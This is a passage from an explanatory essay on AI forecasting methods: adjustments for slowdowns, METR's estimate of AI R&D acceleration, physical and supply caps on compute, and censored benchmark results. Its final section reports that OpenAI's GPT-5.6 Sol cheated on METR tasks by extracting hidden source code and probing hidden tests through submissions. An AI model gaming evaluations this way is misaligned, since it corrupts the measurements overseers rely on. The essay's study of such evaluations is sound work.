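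That reader has to put the politics back in to get a forecast for the real world. If *s* is the probability of a deliberate slowdown, the chance that the milestone arrives by a given date is

(1 − *s*) × (chance without a slowdown) + *s* × (chance with one)

Halstead gave an 80% chance of arrival by January 2035, assuming no slowdown. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that one would reduce Halstead's figure to 40%, the overall chance falls to 68% and the chance of a later arrival rises from 20% to 32%. A long slowdown therefore adds most to the late tail. A one-year pause would barely change a 90th percentile in the 2080s, but it could move an early percentile from 2027 to 2028.

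By then, a slowdown in AI development was a real possibility. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

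The change of condition also makes it harder to compare forecasts over time. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2085 dates from before the project settled the question. If a later forecast has a shorter upper tail, some of the difference may come from excluding slowdowns rather than from new evidence about AI. If a major slowdown does happen, nobody can properly score the conditional forecasts, because their condition will not have been met.

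### Two ranges for Anthropic's acceleration

METR made a similar adjustment in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, from a benchmark estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) to an overall judgement of about 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3). Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the conclusions at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself).

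The benchmark estimate concerns scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The overall judgement is slightly broader and compares how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Those last two numbers are neither strict limits nor the ends of a confidence interval, although Mowshowitz's summary labels them "CI". METR's range is wider than the statistical interval mainly at the lower end, which is 35% below the central estimate instead of 21%. The upper end of both is about 50% above it.

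An objection by the philosopher Toby Ord shows why METR's wider range matters. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimated from the scores a speed-up of only about 1.4, which is below the confidence interval but within METR's wider range. The confidence interval covers chance variation around one way of fitting the trend, but Ord was questioning the fit itself.

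METR tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and almost every version still gave a factor of about two. Anthropic's estimate in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model was lower, at 1.7. Infobae reports that the estimates differed because METR included models Anthropic hadn't released.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

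Shlegeris's reply is a good answer to the claim that METR relied on a single line fitted to some test scores, but it also means outsiders can't check the answer. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

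Private evidence did not give METR a narrower range than the public scores alone, apparently because much of it was hard to interpret. METR wrote that its team still had significant disagreements, and that the doubling was the view of most of the staff on the project. METR also listed errors that could run either way, including the index's bias towards easily checked tasks. The estimate of 2 could be too high if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, or too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.

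Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. In August the company publicly reported a speed-up of less than 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell from either figure whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

The uncertainty also grows when forecasters use the estimate in further calculations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if capabilities are improving twice as fast. Computing power didn't accelerate, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, she squares that figure to get a labour speed-up of four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find, which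 brings her to roughly ten. Squaring alone turns METR's 1.3 and 3 into 1.7 and 9. Cotra calls the result very uncertain. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so she was also relying on her colleagues' judgement.

### Can anyone check an adjustment?

These adjustments are easy to criticize because no equation determines their size. Halstead said the model's probabilities felt too confident, but his reasons don't justify cutting them by ten percentage points rather than five or twenty. A forecaster could use the same freedom to adjust any model's results to match what they already believed.

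The format of a question can also affect the forecast. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different forecasts depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. Halstead used the first format and Lifland the second, which may explain some of the difference between their adjustments.

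The outcome will be only weak evidence of whether the model's 70% or Halstead's 60% was the better forecast. If the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 without a slowdown, the result will favour the model by odds of 7 to 6, and someone who began with equal trust in both would put 54% on the model. If it doesn't, the result will favour Halstead by 4 to 3, and the same person would put 57% on Halstead.

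The direction of the adjustment is also uncertain. Unknown problems usually seem like a reason to expect delay, because simple models leave out steps that take time in practice, but forecasters can also miss things that speed progress up. Ryan Greenblatt, whose views had helped persuade Kokotajlo to assume slower growth in coding uplift, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong.

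Still, a forecaster who publishes the model's percentiles unchanged is also making a judgement, equivalent to setting *w* at zero. The history of these models makes that very hard to defend, since correcting the *AI 2027* model moved Lifland's median by more than two years. A rough allowance for error is better than none, even if nobody can show it is the right size. The complaint better supports publishing the model's output alongside the adjusted forecast, and stating the probability of model error and the fallback distribution so that others can replace them.

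## How do physical and technical limits cap the upper tail?

Allowing for errors in a model usually widens a forecast, but physical and technical limits can narrow it by ruling out some of the highest values. In the invented example, the time horizon after two years had a 99th percentile of about 94,000 hours, and the formula set no upper bound. To cap such a forecast, a forecaster has to know what the limit applies to and how firm it is, then decide what to do with the probability above it.

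### Which limits are firm?

The firmest limits are logical, since no AI can score more than 100% on a test or automate more than 100% of a job. The practical ceiling on a test can be lower, because some questions may be unanswerable as written or have wrong answers in the key. If 6% of the questions are faulty, an AI that gets everything right will score about 94%. A score of 98% would suggest that the AI had memorised the key, including its errors.

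AI's capabilities can exceed the highest level a test can measure, and time horizons have no logical maximum. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours concerns its current tasks, so it is not a reason to cap a forecast of AI's actual time horizon at 16 hours.

Physical limits are also firm, although what they imply for AI is less certain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve by about six and a half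 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching that limit.

The ten erasures are a rough guess, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Ordinary chips will probably stop improving much sooner. Almost all the energy they use turns into heat, which limits how densely engineers can pack circuits. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology can become only about 200 times more efficient.

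Energy also limits the number of chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these two increases would allow roughly five orders of magnitude more chips, and capturing all the sun's energy would allow another nine.

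These limits are too far away to matter much for a forecast of 2028 or 2030. If better chips added six orders of magnitude and making more of them added five, computing power would grow by a factor of 10¹¹. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Even at that pace, growing by a factor of 10¹¹ would take almost 16 years.

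Limits on supply apply sooner but are less fixed. Power stations, chip factories and budgets restrict how much computing power a company can have by a given date, but companies can build more capacity. Limits on software efficiency are the least certain, because no known law sets the minimum computation needed for a given level of ability.

### Four ways to apply a cap

Suppose the forecaster in the invented example decides that the time horizon can't exceed 4,096 hours, or about two years of work. This cap is near the 82nd percentile of the original distribution, so about 18% of the probability lies above it. In the formulas below, *K* is the cap and *F*(*x*) is the original cumulative probability at *x*.

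With clamping, every simulated result above *K* becomes *K*:

capped result = min(original result, *K*)

Truncation deletes the probability above the cap and rescales the rest to sum to one. For any *x* up to *K*, the new cumulative probability is

*F*(*x*) / *F*(*K*)

If the cap is itself uncertain, the simulation can draw a new cap for each run and keep the lesser of the forecast and the cap. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the cap is at or below *x*. If the cap is independent of the forecast, the chance that the result exceeds *x* is

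(1 − *F*(*x*)) × (1 − *G*(*x*))

The forecaster can also change the growth curve so that it levels off as it approaches the cap. With logistic growth from 16 hours, the horizon after *t* months is

*K* / (1 + (*K*/16 − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*D*))

where *D* is the initial doubling time. These are the results in hours, using an uncertain cap with a median of 4,096 hours and an 80% range of 1,024 to 16,384:

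| Treatment | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 94,000 |
| Clamping | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Truncation | 233 | 765 | 2,570 | 3,880 |
| Uncertain cap | 250 | 890 | 3,850 | 12,700 |
| Growth that levels off | 242 | 822 | 2,730 | 3,930 |

Clamping and truncation use the same cap but rest on different assumptions. Clamping allows a doubling time of 2.67 months, for example, but assumes that the horizon stops growing at 4,096 hours. Truncation rules out all doubling times under three months. It therefore lowers the chance of reaching 1,024 hours by month 24 from 50% to 39%, even though 1,024 hours is far below the cap.

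Clamping is right if progress would stop at a barrier, while truncation is right if a result above the cap would mean that the inputs were wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows that the best AI's horizon had not passed 4,096 hours by a certain date, but doesn't know the actual horizon. This is evidence against the fastest growth rates, and truncation applies it correctly.

An uncertain cap usually reflects what people know better than a fixed cap does, because few people could defend choosing 4,096 hours over 3,000 or 6,000. It also avoids putting 18% of the probability on a single value. But the simple formula assumes that the cap is independent of the forecast, which can be wrong because heavy investment might both speed up progress and raise the limit on chips.

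Modelling growth as levelling off is often the most realistic approach, but it requires the forecaster to know how growth slows as well as where it stops. In this example, assuming logistic growth lowers the median by a fifth, because the slowdown becomes noticeable long before the horizon reaches the cap.

### The cap sets the mean

Because the uncapped example has an infinite mean, any finite mean that the forecaster reports depends on where the distribution stops. These are the means with clamping:

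| Cap | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 hours | about 1,640 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 8,192 hours | about 2,190 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 65,536 hours | about 4,000 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | about 6,700 hours | 1,024 hours |

Only about one run in 1,000 exceeds a million hours, or 500 years of work, but the mean is four times as large with a cap at that level as with the lowest cap. A forecaster who reports a mean therefore has to justify the cap as carefully as the growth rate.

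### How far can software improve?

Forethought's model of a "software intelligence explosion" relies heavily on an estimated limit. The model begins when AI can fully automate AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays fixed, and AI improves only its own software. Forethought draws four inputs at random:

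| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of adding more parallel researchers (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |

Each time software doubles, the model multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

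2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

With the median inputs, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. But *r* falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, where progress stops. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress slows from then on. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress starts to slow after fewer than two orders of magnitude.

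Forethought built the 6-to-16 range in two parts. It assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸ operations, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for a human's lifetime of learning. That leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widened to between two and six. It then estimated how much more efficient learning could be than it is in humans:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
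|---|---|
| More data than a person sees in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

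The range could be too wide as well as too high, because the seven gains are unlikely to all be at their low ends together, or all at their high ends. If the gains were independent, and each range covered the same share of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range for the total with the same coverage would be about 6.5 to 11.4. But Forethought describes several of the gains as guesswork, so the individual ranges may be too narrow. Forethought also acknowledges that the total is much larger than any gain so far. The largest past gain it cites from Epoch AI is two orders of magnitude in three years, in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

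Forethought's separate study of physical limits uses the same range of four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements over human learning. It starts from a training run of 10²⁹ operations, adds five orders of magnitude to match human efficiency, and takes the midpoint of the resulting range, 12 orders of magnitude. This is close to the other study's median of 11, but because both studies use the same range for improvements over human learning, the agreement is not independent support for either estimate.

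Forethought measures the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting both hardware and software. One such year is roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The limit lowers the chance of ten years of progress in one year much more than it lowers the chance of three. A reader who experimented with the model found that the limit lowered the three-year figure by only 5% to 10%. For ten years, the reader got about 60% with no limit and 33% if *r* stayed constant until software hit the limit. The figure is 18% in Forethought's version, where *r* falls steadily. Assuming a gradual slowdown instead of a sudden stop therefore nearly halves the chance, even with the limit in the same place.

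Forethought says this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit, or they might collapse much earlier because further gains require huge experiments that nobody has the chips to run. In an exchange with a reader, one of the model's authors suggested a sceptical argument for an early collapse. Even if *r* starts at 4 and the limit is 15 orders of magnitude away, *r* could easily fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude. The model would then be too aggressive, because it keeps *r* above 1 for three quarters of the distance to the limit. Forethought also cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

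Forethought tried two variants of the model. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new AI barely changed the results. Having AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. That variant also used higher values of *r* and put the limit 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, because it started from weaker AI.

In every version of the model, an assumption sets the top of the distribution. The main version assumes that software never improves by more than 16 orders of magnitude, which rules out more than 16 years of progress in one year. Forethought acknowledges that this leaves out the possibility of a new kind of AI that breaks the pattern, and says its model underestimates both tails.

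### Taking the tightest constraint

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated a supply limit instead. It asked how large a training run a company could carry out by 2030, and considered four constraints separately:

| Constraint | What might be available | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
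| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Limited by delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run needs all four, so the tightest constraint sets the limit. Epoch's overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, with power likely to run short first. This is an uncertain cap made from several others:

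largest run = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit)

The lowest of several uncertain limits tends to be lower than any of the separate estimates suggests. Suppose power and chips each have a 50% chance of allowing a certain training run. If they are independent, the chance that both allow it is only 25%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about a third. Epoch assumed a correlation of that size between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because heavy investment in one would probably come with investment in the other.

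When a company has alternatives, the least restrictive one sets the limit. It could train a model at one very large site or spread the work over several, so Epoch calculated the limit for each option and used the higher one.

The power estimate shows how sensitive such a cap can be to its assumptions. Epoch expected US data-centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and non-AI uses to need 60, which left 30 for AI. It assumed that the best-supplied company could use 26% of this, or about 8 gigawatts, for one training run. If total capacity reached 100 gigawatts instead of 90, the amount left for AI would rise by a third. Most of the uncertainty comes from growth rates and how companies share the supply, not from physics.

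Construction since then has kept the projection plausible. Epoch expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest are now close to 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in the second half of 2028.

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. By the ratio in Epoch AI's study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 22 million. Epoch reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, a single site could support such a run by early 2029. But known plans are slower than this trend. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, when the trend would give more than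 6 million.

The largest known training runs have grown more slowly than fourfold a year since August 2024. The largest that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while fourfold annual growth would have led to about 7 × 10²⁶. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3.8-fold a year from mid-2026. Companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, so there may have been larger ones.

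Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lull in very large training runs to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. It predicts that the lull will be temporary. The second explanation shows why the largest feasible training run is a poor forecast of the largest actual one, because a company with enough chips for a larger run may have a better use for them. With more efficient methods, AI can also keep improving while training runs stay well below the cap.

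Chip supply may become a tighter constraint if training runs return to their earlier pace. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI can't yet tell whether growth is slowing further. Training runs can grow fivefold a year only if companies train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips for each run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking all of it would increase their combined share only three- to fivefold.

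Money is the least fixed of the supply limits. In 2024, Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would require a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not settle whether anyone would pay for it. In June 2026, Epoch found that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Two months later, it concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

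Because supply limits can ease over time, they usually slow growth without stopping it. Suppose tighter supply in the invented example makes the doubling time twice as long after the first year. The median after two years falls from 1,024 hours to 362, and the 90th percentile falls from 8,192 to about 1,720. Clamping at 4,096 hours would have left the median at 1,024 and lowered the 90th percentile only to 4,096. A forecaster who expects a shortage should therefore model the slowdown rather than cut off the top of the results.

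### Halstead's caps and floors

Halstead used caps in a forecast of dates, where the upper tail represents late arrival. In August 2026 he adjusted the model's estimate of the time between the Automated Coder and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought some of the simulated waits were too long because the model leaves out AI's help with designing computer hardware. He wrote that including this help would make waits of more than five years "quite unlikely".

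He gave each run a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and infinity. If *L* is the model's wait and *M* is the maximum, the new wait is

min(*L*, *M*)

A 20-year wait is equally likely to stay at 20 years or fall to 10, five or two. A three-year wait stays the same three quarters of the time and otherwise falls to two years. If a run would never have reached the later milestone, it now reaches it within ten years in three cases out of four. Infinity remains an option to keep some probability on very late dates in case hardware progress doesn't help.

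The adjustment lowers the chance of a long wait by less than Halstead's reasoning suggests. Only two of the four maximums are longer than five years, so the adjustment halves the probability of a wait longer than that. If the model gave such a wait a 40% chance, the adjusted forecast would still give it 20%. Halstead may have wanted to hedge, but it is unclear whether he considered 20% "quite unlikely" or had a starting figure below 40% in mind.

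He also thought some waits were too short, because AI research has many steps that must happen in order and a simple model may miss some of them. He raised any wait shorter than six months to six months, with a probability of 25%. This reduces the probability of a wait under six months by a quarter. In a forecast of how capable AI will be soon after the Automated Coder, this floor lowers the high end, because the runs with the fastest progress have the shortest waits.

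Both adjustments put lumps of probability on round numbers, even though nobody expects a wait of exactly two years to be much more likely than one of 23 months. Drawing the maximum from a continuous distribution would remove the lumps, but the rough version lets anyone see and change what Halstead assumed.

### Ceilings inferred from early growth

Halstead's maximums and Forethought's limit rest largely on judgement. A forecaster could instead estimate a ceiling from the data if growth has already slowed substantially, but METR warns against doing this with time horizons, which so far show no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or final levels.

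It is hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from early data. When the horizon is *H* and the ceiling is *K*, growth is slower than it would be without a ceiling by the fraction *H*/*K*. A ceiling 100 times the current horizon would have slowed growth by only 1%, and one ten times the current horizon would have slowed it by 10%. A 10% slowdown would be easy to miss, since METR's confidence interval for the doubling time extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate.

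The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling at ten times the current level, and almost no evidence against one at 100 times. It is not evidence for a ceiling either. If a fitted curve levels off at 4,096 hours, the forecaster should check whether removing one or two AI systems from the data moves the ceiling to 500 or 500,000 hours.

### Evidence or disbelief?

A forecaster can have good grounds for a cap without knowing it precisely. Epoch's power limit was uncertain by a factor of 100, but Epoch calculated it from construction plans and utility forecasts, and new data centres provide evidence for revising it. Forethought's software limit has much weaker support, though Forethought lists possible gains that readers can dispute one by one.

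The cap of 4,096 hours in the invented example isn't based on a physical or technical limit. A forecaster might choose it because 94,000 hours sounds absurd. That reaction may well be right, but it doesn't show where progress would stop. More likely, the forecaster doesn't believe the very short doubling times that produce the highest results, and should change those rather than cap the result.

For instance, the forecaster might argue that companies need time to train and test each new system, so the horizon can't double more often than every two months. Raising any shorter doubling time to two months would cap the horizon at 65,536 hours in month 24. The 90th percentile would stay at 8,192 hours, and the 99th would fall from about 94,000 to 65,536. Other researchers could challenge the two-month minimum with data on how often companies release better systems.

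Capping the output hides the problem that produced the absurd value. If the distribution for the doubling time is too wide, its slow end may be wrong too, and a cap on high horizons would not correct that. If the growth curve is wrong, the median may also need to change. Truncation would move the median, but by an amount that depends on the cap and is unrelated to the error in the curve.

One way to test a cap is to ask whether the forecaster would have chosen it before seeing the results. Epoch's limits on electricity, chips, data and delays pass, because Epoch could have estimated them without any forecast of AI's abilities. A cap fails if the forecaster chose it to bring the 90th percentile down to a number that looks reasonable. Halstead's maximums fall somewhere in between. He had a specific reason for thinking the model's long waits were too long, but he chose the adjustment after seeing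 the model's output, and his reason doesn't explain why the maximums should be two, five or ten years in particular.

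## Should an extreme upper value be shown, marked or withheld?

A cap makes sense when the values above it are impossible, but many of the strangest numbers in AI forecasting are possible but unreliable. The test behind them may have run out of hard tasks, or the model that produced them may rely on a bad assumption. In June 2026 METR published a time horizon estimate whose confidence interval went up to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. No physical law rules that out, but METR told readers not to rely on it.

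### Impossible, unmeasurable or badly modelled

Suppose a simulation produces a training run of 10³² operations in 2030. Epoch AI's highest estimate of what power supplies could support by then was 2 × 10³⁰ operations, so the simulated run would need about 50 times as much electricity as that estimate allows. A forecaster who accepts Epoch's reasoning should cap the result by clamping or truncation, or preferably with an uncertain limit.

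A value can also be possible but beyond what a test can measure. If the longest task in a test takes a person 30 hours, the test can't distinguish an AI with a 60-hour horizon from one with a 600-hour horizon. The tester should then report a censored value, such as "at least 16 hours", instead of capping the result.

If the doubt is about the model, the forecaster should widen the range and explain why. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours for the newer model, an increase of almost three doublings. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Applying the same increase to both ends gives 38 to 479 hours, before allowing for any error in the size of the increase.

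The analysis also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. This is some support for a long horizon, but three tasks are very few. An AI with a 25% chance on each would pass at least two about 16% of the time.

Widening a range accounts for random errors better than systematic ones. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human completion times, METR's intervals became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A forecaster has to describe such a systematic error in words or publish a second estimate, because a slightly wider interval around the old number would still have the wrong centre.

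It helps to ask what evidence would change a suspicious upper value, because the answer depends on what makes it suspicious. If the value is censored because the test tasks were too short, longer tasks would replace it with a measurement, but they wouldn't relieve a shortage of electricity. New power stations could raise a supply limit, but they wouldn't show whether the growth curve was badly chosen.

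### A chart with its top cut off

In April 2026, critics complained that METR's chart of time horizons cut off the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. They considered this especially misleading because the interval was lopsided and the missing part was on its longer side. They wrote that Opus 4.6 might have been a year ahead of METR's trend, and that readers couldn't see that possibility on the chart.

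The numbers support them, since going from 12 hours to 66 takes about two and a half doublings, or ten and a half months at the pace METR had measured since 2023. METR's page showed the full interval, but only when readers hovered over the model's dot, as Understanding AI pointed out.

METR's staff had been open about how uncertain the measurements were. In January, METR (2026) gave the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, then 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and added, "we mean those error bars". David Rein of METR said much the same about the later results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But people who saw only a copy of the chart wouldn't have seen these warnings.

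Lawrence Chan of METR replied to the critics, agreeing that the intervals were large but not that they were "egregious". He said most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, so differences between models were generally significant even when their intervals overlapped.

This works because METR gives the models the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, all the strong models will score too high together. Suppose two estimates each have a standard deviation of *σ* on a logarithmic scale, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of

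*σ* × √(2 × (1 − *ρ*))

If the estimates for two models each have a standard error of *σ*, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.41*σ* when their errors are independent, but only 0.63*σ* when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. METR can therefore be fairly sure that one model is better than another while being very unsure how long a task either can complete.

That answers the complaint that the intervals make the ranking useless, but it doesn't justify cropping one of them. Chan seemed to accept this, since he thought the real solution was probably to present the uncertainty better. A chart has to end somewhere, but METR could have drawn an arrow at the edge and printed "66 hours" beside it.

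The critics also wanted more long tasks, and Chan said METR was working on them. One attempt, a task set called MirrorCode that METR made with Epoch AI, was less representative than the existing suite, and AI systems seemed to have partly mastered it before it was finished. Another participant in the discussion expected the cost of making and timing long tasks to grow exponentially, and thought METR might never be able to tell whether a horizon exceeded 200 hours. If so, testers will regularly have to report results beyond the range of their tests.

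### At least 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, gives the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

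"At least 16 hours" most likely means that METR's best estimate was 16 hours or higher, in the range where it no longer trusts exact values. The interval extends down to 8.5 hours, probably to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. The two figures are therefore compatible, but 16 hours is not a guaranteed minimum. The best-supported minimum is 8.5 hours, and only about 2.5% of METR's bootstrap results would fall below it.

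The upper end of the interval has much less support, because 55 hours is nearly twice the length of the longest task. METR can't trust that figure as an upper bound if it doesn't trust it as a point estimate, so the top of the interval is best treated as open-ended.

Censored values also need special treatment when forecasters fit a trend. For an ordinary measurement, a fitted model is scored on the probability density it gives to the exact value. For a value known only to be above a bound *c*, the forecaster uses the probability of any result above the bound:

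1 − *F*(*c*)

Here *F* is the cumulative probability under the fitted trend, including measurement error. Trends that predict 20 or 200 hours both fit "at least 16 hours" well, but a trend that predicts 4 hours fits it badly.

Treating a lower bound as an exact value can make steady growth appear to slow. Suppose the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and a tester measures it perfectly up to 16 hours. The tester records the next two values, 32 and 64 hours, as "at least 16". A forecaster who enters both as 16 and fits a straight line to the logarithms will get a doubling time of 5.6 months instead of four. The last three points will also look like a plateau.

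Leaving out the two censored results would give the correct doubling time in this tidy example. With real measurements, it can bias the trend, because a strong model stays in the data only if its score happens to come out low.

The limit of 16 hours depends on the set of tasks used and will change when the tasks do. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks, so a published bound should name the version of the test. Otherwise, someone who later compares "at least 16 hours" with a new estimate of 40 hours may think the AI has improved when only the test has changed.

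### How cheating produced three estimates

On 26 June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A shortage of long tasks was again part of the problem, but the model had also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

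METR uses AI systems, keyword searches and manual checks to find cheating, and several people review the suspicious attempts before deciding how to score them. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it could also count them as successes or leave them out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice changed the result enormously.

A small invented example shows why. An AI makes eight attempts at a 16-hour task. It solves the task properly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Rearranging METR's logistic curve gives the 50% horizon implied by a success rate *p* on a task of length *t*:

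*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

With a slope *β* of 0.6, about the same as for Opus 4.6, the three scoring rules give these results, shown here beside METR's real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 25% | 2.6 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
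| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 75% | 100 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

In the example, rescoring four attempts multiplies the horizon by almost 40. METR's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest.

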